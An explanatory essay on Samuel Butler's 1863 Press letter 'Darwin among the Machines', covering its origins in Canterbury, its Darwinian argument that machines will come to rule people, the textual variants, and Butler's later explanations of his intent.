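# Samuel Butler's 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines"

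## What was the letter, and how did it come to be written?

"Darwin among the Machines" is a letter to the editor of the Press, a daily newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, which published it on 13 June 1863. It was signed "Cellarius" and ran from the front page onto page two, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about machines that reproduce. Cellarius argued that machines were developing so much faster than plants and animals that they would one day rule over humanity. He concluded that people should destroy every machine immediately, and that if they could not, this proved they were already slaves.

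Cellarius was the pen name of Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old sheep farmer who later became a well-known novelist. In Latin, a *cellarius* is a butler, the servant in charge of the storeroom or cellar, so friends who knew Latin could probably have guessed who he was. A reader who wrote to the Press in 1960 about *Butler and Mesopotamia* described the pen name as a latinised form of Butler's name.

### The sheep farmer and the newspaper

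Butler was a clergyman's son from Nottinghamshire, and his grandfather had been Charles Darwin's headmaster at Shrewsbury School. *Butler, Samuel* (Robinson, 1990), an entry in the Dictionary of New Zealand Biography, outlines his early life. He took a first in classics at Cambridge in 1858 and then declined to become a priest. He wanted to study art, but his father strongly disapproved and eventually paid for him to emigrate. Butler sailed on 1 October 1859 and landed at Lyttelton, the port of Christchurch, on 27 January 1860. He took up sheep country in the mountains above the upper Rangitata River and called his run Mesopotamia. It eventually covered about 55,000 acres and employed seven men, and in four years he doubled his capital to £8,000.

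Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out while Butler was on his way to New Zealand, and he first saw a copy in 1860 or 1861. In a passage reprinted in Jones (1912), *Samuel Butler's lost dialogue*, he recalled that he was then living eighteen miles from the nearest house and three days' ride from a bookshop. He probably wrote the machines letter in the same area. In his 1901 *Preface to the Revised Edition* of *Erewhon*, the satirical 1872 novel that grew partly out of the letter, he said he had written it in the Upper Rangitata district. But he warned that he was relying on memory after more than thirty years, and by 1863 he was also spending long periods in Christchurch.

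In town Butler made friends with James Edward FitzGerald, who had founded the Press. A man named Sale edited the paper from its first issue, on 25 May 1861, until that November. Half a century later, Sale told Henry Festing Jones, Butler's friend and biographer, that a Mr Colborne Veel was editor when Butler's first piece on Darwin appeared. But FitzGerald clearly had some say in what the paper printed. In 1865 Butler sent the Press another article from London. In a covering letter, he asked the recipient not to show the article to FitzGerald, because he was sure FitzGerald would print it, and complained of FitzGerald's "undue lenience" towards his work. Jones printed this letter just ahead of *Darwin among the Machines* in Butler's posthumous *Note-Books* of 1912.

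Butler could have seen few of the machines in the 1863 letter on a back-country run. He mentions levers, pulleys, clocks and watches, but also steam engines and the *Great Eastern*, the enormous iron steamship launched in England in 1858. Canterbury's railway did not open until 1 December 1863, nearly six months after the letter, when Butler rode on the footplate of the first train from Christchurch to Ferrymead as the representative of the Press. His idea of what machinery could do probably owed more to his years in England, and to the English magazines he later called "a very staple article of bush diet", than to anything he saw around him.

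### Natural selection, with cats

In the machines letter, Butler assumes that readers know Darwin's theory. He had explained it to them six months earlier in a dialogue that survives in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a collection edited by his literary executor, R. A. Streatfeild. One speaker, F., admires the *Origin*. The other, C., has read it and didn't like it, and F. asks him to grant a few facts. All plants and animals breed faster than the land can support, so something has to check their numbers. On a good sheep run, for example, 500 ewes soon become 5,000. Quail were plentiful in Canterbury until the settlers' cats, with plenty to eat and no enemies, multiplied and ate them. Once the cats have thinned out the larks as well, F. predicts, famine will kill the weaker and slower cats and leave the strongest and smartest, much as a farmer improves a flock by culling it. The young also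 differ slightly from their parents and can pass the differences on, so each round of culling leaves survivors a little better fitted to their conditions. Over millions of years this process, called natural selection, can turn a few simple forms of life into all the species there are. Butler's machines are closer to the farmer's sheep than to the cats, because people choose which ones to keep.

Te Ara's *Dialogue on On the origin of species*, a page in New Zealand's national online encyclopedia, describes the dialogue as an accurate account of Darwin's book for colonists who had not read it. The speakers also discuss religion. C. protests that if Darwin is right, there was no fall of man and so nothing to redeem. F. replies that he believes in both Christianity and Darwin, and that two true things must be reconcilable even if nobody can yet see how.

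### The quarrel in the Press

The dialogue appeared anonymously on 20 December 1862. On 17 January 1863 the Press carried an unsigned leading article, "Barrel-Organs", that mocked the whole subject. A barrel-organ can play only the few tunes built into it, and the writer held that Darwin's theory was one of the old tunes. According to the writer, Darwin's grandfather Erasmus had proposed it in the previous century, and there were traces of it in Giordano Bruno, whom the Inquisition burnt in 1600. The article ended with polar bears that swim about catching flies for so long that they get the fins they wish for.

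Butler replied on 21 February as "A.M.", posing as an outsider who found fault with both sides. A.M. first scolded Butler, who had written the dialogue, as rash, self-satisfied and "but little versed in habits of literary composition". He then summarised the leading article as a series of non sequiturs, including that Darwin is wrong because Bruno was a pantheist and died at the stake. He was angriest about the bear, writing that Darwin had reported only that the explorer Hearne once saw a black bear swimming for hours with its mouth open, catching insects almost like a whale.

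His opponent replied on 14 March as "The Savoyard", a name taken from the street musicians from Savoy who carried barrel-organs. He quoted a note by Erasmus Darwin suggesting that the first insects might have been parts of flowers that had come loose. Four days later A.M. conceded the point and asked how the discovery of the egg could count against the chicken. He argued that a speculation, in which a man glimpses something far off, differs from a theory, in which he has looked until he sees it clearly.

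On 11 April, the Savoyard quoted the passage about bears from his copy of the *Origin*. It included a sentence missing from A.M.'s copy, in which Darwin saw no difficulty in natural selection making bears more and more aquatic until the result was a creature "as monstrous as a whale". The editor of the Press checked the third edition, the only one to hand, found A.M.'s shorter version there, and concluded that the two men were quoting from different editions. So neither had misquoted his own copy, though even the longer passage attributes the change to natural selection and not to the bears' wishes.

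A.M. ended the exchange on 22 June with a short note about hybrid ducks at the London zoo that had stayed fertile for three or four generations. He feared that readers would be "dead sick of Darwin" by then.

The machines letter was printed during the quarrel, after the Savoyard's last letter and nine days before A.M.'s. The order in which Butler wrote them is less certain. A.M.'s note is dated 17 May, so unless that is a misprint, the Press held it for five weeks, and Butler may have finished replying to the Savoyard well before the Cellarius letter appeared. Either way, he kept the machines letter separate from the quarrel. In it he doesn't discuss bears, barrel-organs or whether Darwin was right, but applies the theory to something else.

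Butler explained to Darwin why he had written as A.M. in a letter of 1 October 1865. Two or three people whose opinion he valued had criticised the dialogue severely in his hearing, and he deferred to them by taking on "another character" with a cooler tone, although he was "really exceedingly angry". He also told Darwin that he believed his opponent was the Bishop of Wellington, Charles John Abraham. Streatfeild did not know why Butler believed this, but supposed that he might have heard it privately at the newspaper. Butler did not explain in the letter why he had used the name Cellarius, but he liked to disguise himself in print. In October 1863 the Press ran a savage review of his first book, *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement*, which his father had compiled from his letters home, and Robinson thinks that Butler almost certainly wrote the review himself.

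### Haast, the Philosophical Society and Darwin

Butler, writing as Cellarius, ends the letter by offering his subject as a field of research "gratis to the members of the Philosophical Society". He almost certainly meant the Philosophical Society of Canterbury, also known as the Philosophical Institute, which Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Canterbury Branch* page dates to 1862. The society was small, in a province of about 17,000 people. According to the Royal Society of New Zealand's *Canterbury Branch History*, about 35 members attended the dinner on 2 October 1862 where the first president, Julius von Haast, gave his address. Haast was the provincial geologist, a friend of Butler's and a correspondent of Darwin's. The members were also friendly to Darwin. On 7 August 1863, eight weeks after the machines letter, they elected him an honorary member unanimously, with the clergymen voting in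 favour, as Haast reported in a letter to Darwin.

Darwin admired one of Butler's pieces in the Press, but it was a dialogue rather than the machines letter. Darwin's letter *To an editor*, dated 24 March and most likely from 1863, offered a "Dialogue on Species" from a New Zealand newspaper for reprinting and praised it for giving "so clear & accurate a view" of his theory. If that year is right, he wrote eleven weeks before the machines letter appeared. Even if it is wrong, he can't have meant the machines letter, because he called the piece a dialogue and the machines letter has no speakers. Jones, who bought Darwin's note from a London dealer in 1912 for 27s 6d, ruled out the machines letter on similar grounds while searching for the lost dialogue.

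A second compliment from Darwin also refers to the dialogue. His letter *To Julius von Haast* of 18 July 1863 asks whether Haast wrote a "very amusing & really excellently done Dialogue on Natural Selection". Haast's note of 12 May had only recently reached Darwin, which suggests that the post took about two months, so the 13 June newspaper containing "Darwin among the Machines" would still have been at sea.

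The machines letter reached Darwin by the end of the year. In December 1863 he was too ill to write, and his wife Emma wrote to the botanist J. D. Hooker, passing on "2 squibs by the Author of the Dialogue". The editors of Darwin's correspondence identify these as the Cellarius letter and a piece that the Press printed on 15 September. Haast had told the Darwins that the squibs "made a noise", and also, it seems, that Butler had not thought them fit for publication but the editor put them in. This is third-hand, though it fits what Butler wrote in 1865 about FitzGerald's leniency. Emma recorded no opinion of her husband's about either piece. Darwin kept his copy of the machines letter, which Cambridge University Library catalogues among his papers as *Darwin among the machines*.

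### The text

Most modern readers know the letter from two reprints made after Butler's death in 1902, one in Jones's edition of the *Note-Books* (1912) and the other in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). The texts differ only in small details. For example, people set the machines right "if they are sick" in the 1912 text and "when they are sick" in the 1914 text.

The Press, which first published Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, printed the letter again on 5 December 1935, in the week of his centenary. The Evening Post's *A Prophet Among the Machines* (1935) also marked the centenary. The 1935 text of the letter is the least reliable of the three, although it comes from the original newspaper. Some of its changes are trivial, such as "mechanical contrivances" for "mechanical appliances", but others alter the sense. In the 1912 and 1914 texts, Butler finds it "impossible to refrain" from asking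 where the growth of machinery will end. In the 1935 text, he says "we shall refrain" from asking, even though he then asks. The 1935 text also changes the "reproductive organs of the machines" to those "of the animals".

The 1935 text also lacks some 300 words from the middle of the letter. It includes the question of what creature will succeed man as ruler of the earth but omits Butler's answer, that people are making their own successors and giving them a self-acting power that will do for machines what intellect has done for humans. The next sentence refers to the state of things "which we have been above attempting to describe", but the description is missing. The omitted words were in the original. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, which reproduces the front page of 13 June 1863, quotes several phrases from the passage and cites that page as their source. The 1912 and 1914 texts are therefore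 better to quote from.

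## Why did Butler think machines would come to rule over people?

Machines do not revolt in the 1863 letter. Butler expected them to end up on top because people would go on improving them and would become more and more tied to them. He offered his reasons as "a few imperfect hints" and scattered them through the letter, but they fit together as an argument in seven steps:

1. Machines form a new kingdom of nature. Plants developed slowly out of minerals and animals came after plants, and now "an entirely new kingdom has sprung up", the mechanical kingdom. The machines of 1863 are only its crude early members.
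2. Machines descend from earlier machines as species descend from earlier species. The ancestor of them all, the "one primordial type", is the lever.
3. Among machines, "subservience to the use of man" plays the part that natural selection plays among plants and animals. People keep and copy the machines that are useful to them, a process that might be called selection by human use.
4. Machines advance with "gigantic strides", while plants and animals change slowly.
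5. People are constantly giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", the ability to run and correct themselves. This will do for machines what intellect has done for humans.
6. People become "more subservient" to machines every day, as more of them spend their lives tending or improving them.
7. Machine supremacy is therefore "simply a question of time".

Most of Butler's evidence is about how machines descend from earlier machines and how fast they change. His conclusion depends at least as much on machines gaining the power to act on their own and on people becoming subservient to them, but he gives much less support for these claims.

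### The ship, the watch and the tobacco pipe

Butler uses the *Great Eastern* to show how far machines had come. The ship was 692 feet long, with five steam engines and room for 4,000 passengers, and nobody built a bigger one for some forty years. Butler compares it with the lever, the wedge, the inclined plane, the screw and the pulley. He then traces all of these back to the lever, because "analogy would lead us one step further".

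Butler's suggestion, by analogy, that all machines descend from the lever uses almost the same words as a passage near the end of the *Origin*, where Darwin moved from a handful of ancestors for all plants and animals to a single one. Darwin immediately added that analogy may be a deceitful guide, but Butler left that out. Analogy is certainly a poor guide to the ancestry of machines, since a screw is an inclined plane wrapped round a cylinder and it's hard to see how it could descend from a lever. But Butler's prediction that machines would come to rule over people would work just as well if machines had five ancestors instead of one.

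Butler also discusses the watch, because the ship alone might suggest that machines progress by getting bigger. The watch is "but a development of the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century" and much smaller than they were, just as some living vertebrates are far smaller than their early relatives. If everyone took to watches, he says, clocks would become extinct "like the earlier saurians". He also calls the watch a "little animal" and admires the "intelligent play" of its parts, wording that assumes some of what he is trying to show.

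A friend who read the letter in manuscript asked what Butler meant by rudimentary organs in machines, and Butler answered in a footnote. A rudimentary organ is a part that no longer has a use but shows descent from an ancestor in which it had one. Butler's example is the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. On very early pipes, the knob was broad and flat so that a smoker could rest the hot bowl on a table without marking the table. Later pipes still had the knob, but it was too small to support the pipe.

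The useless knob on a tobacco pipe is the best evidence in the letter that machines have ancestors. A pipemaker copying older pipes might keep the knob, but nobody designing a pipe from scratch would add it. Butler thought such leftovers were rarer in machines than in animals because human selection acts faster than natural selection, though less surely.

### How much faster?

Butler doesn't put a number on the difference in speed, but two of his own figures allow a rough comparison. From the clocks of the thirteenth century to the watches of 1863 is about 600 years. In Butler's 1862 dialogue, F. says that the differences between a camel and a pig could not have come about in six thousand years, but that in six hundred million years "it is not incredible". Dividing one period by the other gives:

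600,000,000 years ÷ 600 years = 1,000,000

On these figures, machines changed about a million times faster than animals. Butler did not make this calculation, and it only illustrates his claim. F. probably chose 600 million as an enormous number to set against 6,000. Modern estimates put the last common ancestor of camels and pigs at about 60 million years ago, which would cut the ratio to about 100,000. We also have no unit for measuring whether a clock differs from a watch as much as a camel differs from a pig. But even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand, machines would still have changed much faster than animals.

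Butler's remark about the promptness of human selection partly explains why machines would evolve faster than living things. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) gives two more reasons, which apply to culture in general, including technology. People deliberately modify what they have learned and pass on the modified version, whereas genetic variation comes from random mutations. Cultural information also spreads by different routes from genetic information. But when that paper appeared, the evidence that culture evolves faster was still anecdotal and nobody had compared the two rates systematically, so Butler's examples of a ship and a watch were not unusually weak evidence by comparison.

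However, the fast improvement of machines doesn't show that they will come to rule over people. A watch made in 1863 was far better than a thirteenth-century clock, but only at telling the time.

### Life as a domestic animal

Butler imagines that machines will surpass people morally as well as in power. They will have no jealousy, avarice or impure desires, and will never feel ambition or a guilty conscience. Some of the troubles they escape, including "the insolence of office", come from Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. They will hardly die, since a machine never wears out in every part at once. People will look up to them as models of self-control, which is odd because they will have no passions to control. It is also unclear why beings that want nothing would govern anyone.

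Butler thinks people will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expects them to be "probably" better off than in their "present wild state", because people treat their own animals kindly on the whole. He claims that eating meat has added more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away, presumably because so many sheep and cattle would never have lived otherwise. Machines can't eat people, and they will need people to build, fuel and repair them, and to bury dead machines or turn them into new ones.

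To show how much machines need people, Butler asks what would happen if every animal in Great Britain except man died and all foreign trade stopped. He argues that a fearful number of people would die, and that machines without people "would be as badly off or even worse". So it would be in the machines' interest to look after us.

Butler's comparison with livestock is less comforting than he makes it sound. Farmers who depend on their sheep still kill them, since they need the flock to survive rather than any particular sheep. Butler also says that man will continue "even to improve" under the machines, but he doesn't explain how. In his dialogue, a flock of sheep improved through "careful culling".

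### Can machines inherit anything?

Natural selection, as F. explains it, depends on offspring that inherit small differences, but watches have no offspring. If nothing passes from one watch to the next, machines don't descend from each other, and the mechanical kingdom is only a figure of speech.

But the design does pass from one watch to the next. A watchmaker copies an existing watch and changes a part, and if customers like the result, other watchmakers copy the change. The knob on the pipe suggests that such copying can preserve even a feature that is no longer useful. So machines can have variation, inheritance and selection without reproducing on their own, as long as people copy them. Butler also points out that people already use machinery in "begetting machinery", and that a machine often becomes the parent of others "after its own kind". He gives no example, but a lathe that cuts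 parts for other lathes would fit.

Machines, however, inherit features differently from animals. Engineers first built steam engines to pump water out of mines, and shipbuilders later put them into ships, whereas one animal species can't take an organ from another. Lines of machines therefore merge as well as split, which makes them hard to sort into genera and species, as Butler suggested doing. This weakens Butler's comparison with biology more than his prediction, which requires only that improvements accumulate. They accumulate faster if designers can borrow from anywhere.

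### Masters or better servants?

A more serious problem for the argument is that people choose which machines to keep. If they keep those that serve them best and soon scrap any that defy them, machines should become excellent servants. Farmers had bred sheep for thousands of years, which made the sheep woollier but no more likely to rule over people.

Butler doesn't discuss this objection, but his remarks on self-acting power suggest an answer. Running unattended is one of the most useful things a machine can do. Many steam engines already had governors, which reduced the supply of steam when the engine ran too fast, so nobody had to stand at the valve. People who only want good servants will therefore keep choosing machines that need less and less supervision. They will also arrange their work around these machines, until they can't easily go back. Many sensible purchases can lead to this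 outcome without anyone wanting it.

Butler's argument is good, but it only shows that people would come to depend on machines. A governor keeps an engine at a speed that somebody has chosen. In 1866, three years after the letter, the *Great Eastern* became the first ship with a steam steering engine that corrected itself, moving the rudder until its position matched the wheel's. The engine took over heavy work from the crew, but the helmsman still chose the course. To rule people as people rule horses, machines would need aims of their own, and Butler simply asserts that self-acting power will grow into the equivalent of intellect.

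Butler could have defended this as F. defends Darwin. F. argues that anyone who accepts that small variations accumulate has no right to reject the large result unless he can show where variation must stop. Likewise, nobody in 1863 could show where the self-acting power of machines must stop. But this argument shows at most that machine intellect is possible, while Butler says that no "truly philosophic mind" could doubt that machine supremacy will come.

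He also never defines "supremacy". He may mean that people can't do without machines, but machines can't do without people either. "Each race is dependent upon the other for innumerable benefits", he writes. His own example of Britain without its animals shows that dependence doesn't decide who rules, since people need their livestock but are still its masters. At Mesopotamia, Butler and his men worked for the sake of the sheep, but the farmer ruled because he decided which sheep would breed and which would die. By that test, people ruled the machines in 1863 and would continue to do so as long as they decided which ones to build.

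Butler might have replied that a farmer can sell his flock, but a country that would starve without its engines can't get rid of them. At the end of the letter he treats people's inability to destroy their machines as proof that people are already slaves. Such dependence is a reasonable meaning for "supremacy", and it fits rulers who have no ambition better than giving orders does. But it is a much weaker claim than his picture of serene beings waited on by "patient slaves", since people could depend on machines that have no minds.

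### What if machines could reproduce?

Butler expects machines to treat people kindly because they will still need human help, but he contradicts himself about whether that need will last. He first says that the delivery of young machines "will remain always in our hands". A few lines later, he says that machines depend on people for the survival of their species only until they develop reproductive organs of their own. He thinks this may well happen because people want it to, and says that nothing would please "our infatuated race" more than "a fertile union between two steam engines".

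Machines that could do this would no longer need people to build them. If they could build a whole engine, they could presumably also repair and fuel one, and then they wouldn't need people for anything on his list. Horses are again the obvious comparison, since their numbers fell steeply in the twentieth century once tractors and lorries could do their work, even though people weren't hostile to them.

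In Butler's defence, the steam engines' romance is a joke, and he says that their days of "flirtation, courtship, and matrimony" are very remote. Machines might also learn to reproduce long before they could dig their own coal, which could still give them some reason to be kind to people. But that reason would last only until they could dig it themselves, and Butler had promised good treatment without any time limit. He doesn't revise the promise, and in the next paragraph he writes that the machines are "gaining ground upon us".

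### Disraeli's machines and Gray's boats

Other writers had already published parts of the argument. Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, described Manchester's factories in his 1844 novel *Coningsby*. In a passage that *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes, the narrator asks why anyone should say that "the machine does not live", when it breathes, moves and has a voice. He finds "machines making machines" the greatest mystery of all. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, connect the passage with a growing awareness that the new machinery could multiply itself. But Disraeli wrote fifteen years before the *Origin*, and the passage has no theory of how machines might change from one generation to the next.

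The American botanist Asa Gray, a friend of Darwin's, came closer to Butler in *Darwin on the Origin of Species*, a review in the Atlantic Monthly for July 1860. Gray used boats as an example. An owner who fits a new rudder to an old boat produces a variation, and "if boats could engender", that boat's offspring would inherit it. People choose the best boats for each purpose and improve them further, until the first simple boat has given rise to scows, skiffs and sloops. The less useful forms in between go out of use and become extinct.

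Gray's review described selection by human use three years before Butler's letter. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, it may contain the first published comparison between the evolution of living things and that of technology, though it's unclear whether Gray was seriously imagining boats that reproduce. Butler doesn't mention Gray in the letter and may never have seen the review.

Gray used boats to explain Darwin's theory about animals, comparing "small things with great", as he put it. Butler reversed the comparison, using the theory about animals to predict what would happen to machines, and then to the people who made them. He also dropped Gray's "if", because he thought machines were already producing machines. Taylor and Dorin's survey of writing about machines that both reproduce and evolve begins with Butler's letter.

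Gray thought that an advance as great as steam navigation called for building a new vessel with a modified design rather than adding an engine to an old boat. He compared this to the separate creation of a species, which he believed could happen alongside natural selection. Butler, by contrast, used a steamship, the *Great Eastern*, to show how far machines had developed from the lever.

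## Did Butler mean the call for a "war to the death"?

Butler almost certainly didn't want anyone to destroy machines, but it is harder to say what he did want. After several paragraphs of forecasting, he says in three sentences that people should declare war on the machines "instantly", destroy "every machine of every sort", and go back at once to "the primeval condition of the race". He then ends the letter with a one-sentence reply to anyone who thinks this impossible.

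Butler is calling for the destruction of much more than steam engines. He counts the lever, the wedge and the screw as machines, and he finds a rudimentary organ on a tobacco pipe. A settler who obeyed him would have had to give up his spade, his axe and his pipe, and Butler doesn't explain how people would feed themselves without tools. He also says that he may join the Philosophical Society's research into machines "at some future and indefinite period", which doesn't fit the urgency of a call for war.

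Butler's readers had good reasons to like machines. In the doctoral thesis *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development* (2011), Kerrigan points out that the colonists had finished a telegraph line from Christchurch to its port in 1862 and had been working on a railway tunnel through the hills since 1860. The critic Herbert Sussman has considered the case for reading the letter as anti-machine propaganda, but Kerrigan finds nothing in the rest of Butler's work to suggest he held such views.

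### The answer to "impossible"

The obvious objection to the war is that people can't destroy their machines. In his fourth sentence, Butler treats this objection as evidence, saying that if people can't, it proves "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This leaves only two possibilities, that people can and should destroy their machines or that they already serve them.

Butler's argument leaves out anyone who thinks that people could destroy their machines but would be foolish to do so, which was surely what most readers thought. A few men with hammers could have wrecked any engine in Canterbury, and the difficulty was what would happen to everyone afterwards. Butler starts with an objector who says the plan is impossible "under the present condition of human affairs", which is an objection about consequences. By the end of the sentence, he has turned it into an admission that machines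 are a race "beyond our power to destroy". He also says that people are "absolutely acquiescent" in their bondage. But if people are content to keep their machines, their failure to destroy them is little evidence that they couldn't.

Part of the argument is sound, since people who can't give a thing up do depend on it. But dependence is servitude only if somebody or something directs what the dependent person does, and farmers depend on their sheep without being ruled by them. Butler's best evidence of such direction comes a paragraph earlier, where he says that more men every day are "bound down as slaves" to tend machines. A stoker did have to do what the engine required, but he did it for wages, and it was the engine's owner who could sack him.

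The argument is also suspiciously hard to refute. Whether people refuse to fight the machines because they can't or because they don't want to, Butler can count the refusal as evidence of their servitude. They could prove they were free only by actually returning to the primeval condition of the race.

Butler treated the objection with more respect in the Book of the Machines, the three chapters of *Erewhon* that grew out of the letter. There he gives the case against machines to an imaginary writer in a country that has since destroyed most of them. Gillott (2011) recounts in *Death by Mangle* that this writer first wants to destroy every machine, then concedes that people would die out within six weeks and settles for destroying those invented in the last 271 years. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, quotes the writer's argument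 that people have multiplied because they had steam power, so taking it away suddenly would be like doubling the population with no extra food. The writer says people must accept a great deal of suffering now or be gradually superseded.

This is a much better argument than the one in the letter. It assumes only that machines become harder to give up the longer people rely on them, not that people are already slaves. It also suggests that by 1872, at least, Butler knew what was wrong with a war on every machine.

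### Why fight a kind master?

Two paragraphs before he calls for war, Butler says that people will probably be better off as the machines' domestic animals than they are now. If so, it isn't clear why people should fight the machines.

Butler may have thought that freedom matters more than comfort. "Servitude" and "bondage" mean something bad even when the master is kind, and readers in 1863, the third year of the American Civil War, had often heard slaves described as contented. But Butler never says in the letter that freedom is worth losing every tool people own.

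The fictional writer in *Erewhon* does say something like this. In the passage that Atmore quotes, he calls life as a domestic animal "dishonourable" and shrinks from the idea that anything could ever surpass the human race. He says he feels the same horror at the idea that his ancestors were ever anything but human, and that he would lose all self-respect if even one of them had been another kind of being a million years ago. Butler himself believed that humans had nonhuman ancestors, so when he finally supplied a motive for fighting the machines, he chose one that an admirer of Darwin would find ridiculous.

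Butler may instead have meant the machines' kindness ironically. He was a sheep farmer telling his readers that meat-eating had made animals happier, and one of his main reassurances is that machines can't eat people. On this reading, the comfortable future he describes is meant to horrify, and war is a natural response to it. But the call for war is at least as exaggerated as the kindness, so it's hard to see why readers should treat only the kindness as ironic.

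Or he may have been making fun of both people who will accept anything as long as it is comfortable and people who want to smash whatever alarms them. *Erewhon* gives some support to this reading, because it separates two opinions that the same "we" had held in the 1863 letter. Butler reuses the domestication passage almost word for word but attributes it to people who are "inclined to acquiesce", and his anti-machine author says he has nothing in common with them.

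This third explanation fits Butler's habits best, since he had already written both sides of the dialogue on Darwin and then attacked it as A.M. But the division in *Erewhon* shows only that he had noticed the conflict by 1872. In 1863 he may have wanted a startling end to a newspaper letter and not minded that it contradicted the middle.

### Was Darwin the target?

Some readers have taken Butler's machines as a joke at Darwin's expense. They reason that if natural selection can be used to "prove" that watches are little animals about to enslave us, there may be something wrong with the theory. In 1872 a reviewer in the Athenaeum, a London weekly, wrote that the machine chapters of *Erewhon* seemed to be an attempt "to reduce to the absurd the whole theory of evolution". Hans-Peter Breuer and Daniel Howard, who edited the novel in 1981, made a milder claim. Kerrigan quotes them as writing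 that Butler, by applying the theory to machines, at least seemed to show that it was "more metaphor than a satisfactory explanation".

Butler probably did not mean the call for a "war to the death" in 1863. He was defending Darwin in the same newspaper that spring, and he praises natural selection in the letter's note on the tobacco pipe, writing that "Man may make mistakes" but "in the long run nature never does so".

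Two years later he reworked the letter as "The Mechanical Creation", an article for a London journal. In it he wrote that the last thing he wished to do was to ridicule "Darwin's magnificent work", as Gillott notes in a later book, *Samuel Butler against the Professionals* (2015). This disclaimer is better evidence than his 1872 disclaimers because he wrote it much sooner after the letter and before the reviewers of *Erewhon* had accused him of anything.

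A joke can still damage something its author admires, and Kerrigan accepts that readers can find the machine pieces "incidentally satirical" of evolutionary theory. But how readers can interpret the letter doesn't show why Butler wrote it.

### Butler's explanations of 1872

Butler published *Erewhon* anonymously in 1872, and the reviews worried him enough to write to Darwin. In that letter, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he calls the idea that machines are about to supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory". He says he first developed the idea "for mere fun", "without a particle of serious meaning", but later put it into *Erewhon* to show "how easy it is to be plausible" and how one can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion. His intended target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736).

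Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop, argued that the way the Bible says God governs people resembles the way nature works, and that this is a reason to think both come from God. When critics found a doctrine hard to believe, he pointed to something just as puzzling in nature, which they already accepted as God's work.

Samuel Butler gave Darwin three reasons for hiding this target. The novel already contained as much heresy as it could bear, an explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and the chapters were funnier without one. He compared the chapters to the mysterious slogans that advertisers painted on walls, such as "Who is Griffiths?" (Griffiths made safes). The target was slightly awkward to confess to Darwin, who had placed a quotation from the *Analogy* at the front of the second edition of the *Origin*, according to the editors of Butler's letter.

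Butler visited the Darwins on 19 May. In *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872*, he told Darwin that he had put himself right in a new preface about "having intended no villainy by the machines". The second edition came out in July with that preface (Standard Ebooks, *Preface to Second Edition*). In it, Butler regrets that reviewers thought he was laughing at Darwin and admits that he is to blame. He is surprised that nobody has guessed which book his "specious misuse of analogy" was aimed at, but he still doesn't name it.

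Without the letter to Darwin, the hint is easy to misread. Peter Mudford, a modern editor of *Erewhon*, took the unnamed book to be William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802), which begins by comparing living things to a watch and infers that they too had a maker. Paley is a reasonable guess, since Butler writes so much about watches. Gillott thinks Paley was one of the targets but accepts Butler's word about the bishop, partly because of Butler's work in a London parish before he emigrated. Butler discovered there that some of the boys had never been baptised, and that nobody could have told which ones from their behaviour. The discovery gave him his own reason to distrust what clergymen inferred about things they couldn't observe.

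### How far do they apply to 1863?

The original letter's many analogies make it easy to read all this back into it. Butler uses the phrase "in like manner" three times, once to argue that machines will be kind to us. Gillott quotes Darwin's grandfather Erasmus, who thought that comparing the essential properties of things leads to discoveries, while a "fanciful similitude" is good only for wit and poetry. Butler mixes the two kinds of comparison, and a reader could learn a good deal about bad analogies by sorting them. The knob on the pipe is an example of the first kind, and the courtship of steam engines is an example of the second.

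But Butler's account counts against reading the 1863 letter as a satire on the bishop. He described two stages to Darwin, and the attack on the *Analogy* belongs to the second, when he was writing *Erewhon*. The preface concerns only the chapters in the novel. All he said in 1872 about the original idea was that he had developed it for fun. Kerrigan therefore thinks that anyone looking for a satirical target in the 1863 letter is missing the point, and on this evidence that seems right.

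Butler's phrase "mere fun" also deserves some skepticism, because he was looking back nine years and trying to reassure a famous man whose good opinion he wanted. But Haast apparently told the Darwins in 1863 that Butler hadn't thought the piece fit to publish, which gives his later account some support.

Butler gave a rather different account in *Unconscious Memory* (1880). He says that reading Darwin had left him wondering how life began, and whether living things might be just very complicated machines. He imagined a clockwork mouse that could run, stop, eat and wash its face. He asked whether there would be any reason left to deny that it was alive if someone kept improving it until it could respond to every emergency a mouse meets. If people were machines of that kind, he reasoned, other machines might become complicated enough to count as living too. He says he wrote the 1863 letter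 after working on this idea for a while. "One must start with a hypothesis, no matter how much one distrusts it", he explains, in a passage that Kerrigan quotes.

Kerrigan builds on this account and calls the letter a light-hearted thought experiment, written to see how plausible Butler could make the idea that machines are a form of life. This explains the classification of machines, the rudimentary organs and the reproducing steam engines, but not the call for war, since finding out whether machines are alive doesn't require destroying them. For the ending, Kerrigan relies on the critic Basil Willey's view that Butler was building a card-castle of ideas to see how high it would go before it fell.

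When Butler told the story this way in 1880, he was defending a theory of heredity that the scientist Ewald Hering had published before him, and he wanted to show that he had reached it independently, step by step. It therefore suited him to describe his early writing on machines as a serious inquiry, just as it had suited him in 1872 to describe it as mere fun. His memory was also poor. He wrote that his second article on machines came "a few days or weeks" after the first, but if Kerrigan has identified it correctly, the Press printed it two years later.

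The two accounts agree that Butler found the idea amusing and did not really believe it. In 1880 he says that the first letter was "certainly not good" and that he had more faith in the views in the second. He also says he was an enthusiastic admirer of Darwin when he wrote them. By 1880 he was attacking Darwin in print, so he had little reason to hide an early joke against him.

### A serious forecast with a joke at the end?

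The artist Joost Rekveld, on a web page that reprints Butler's text, reports that the American writer Lewis Mumford discussed the letter in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970). According to Rekveld, Mumford thought that Butler meant the forecast seriously and that only the call to destroy all machines should not be taken entirely seriously.

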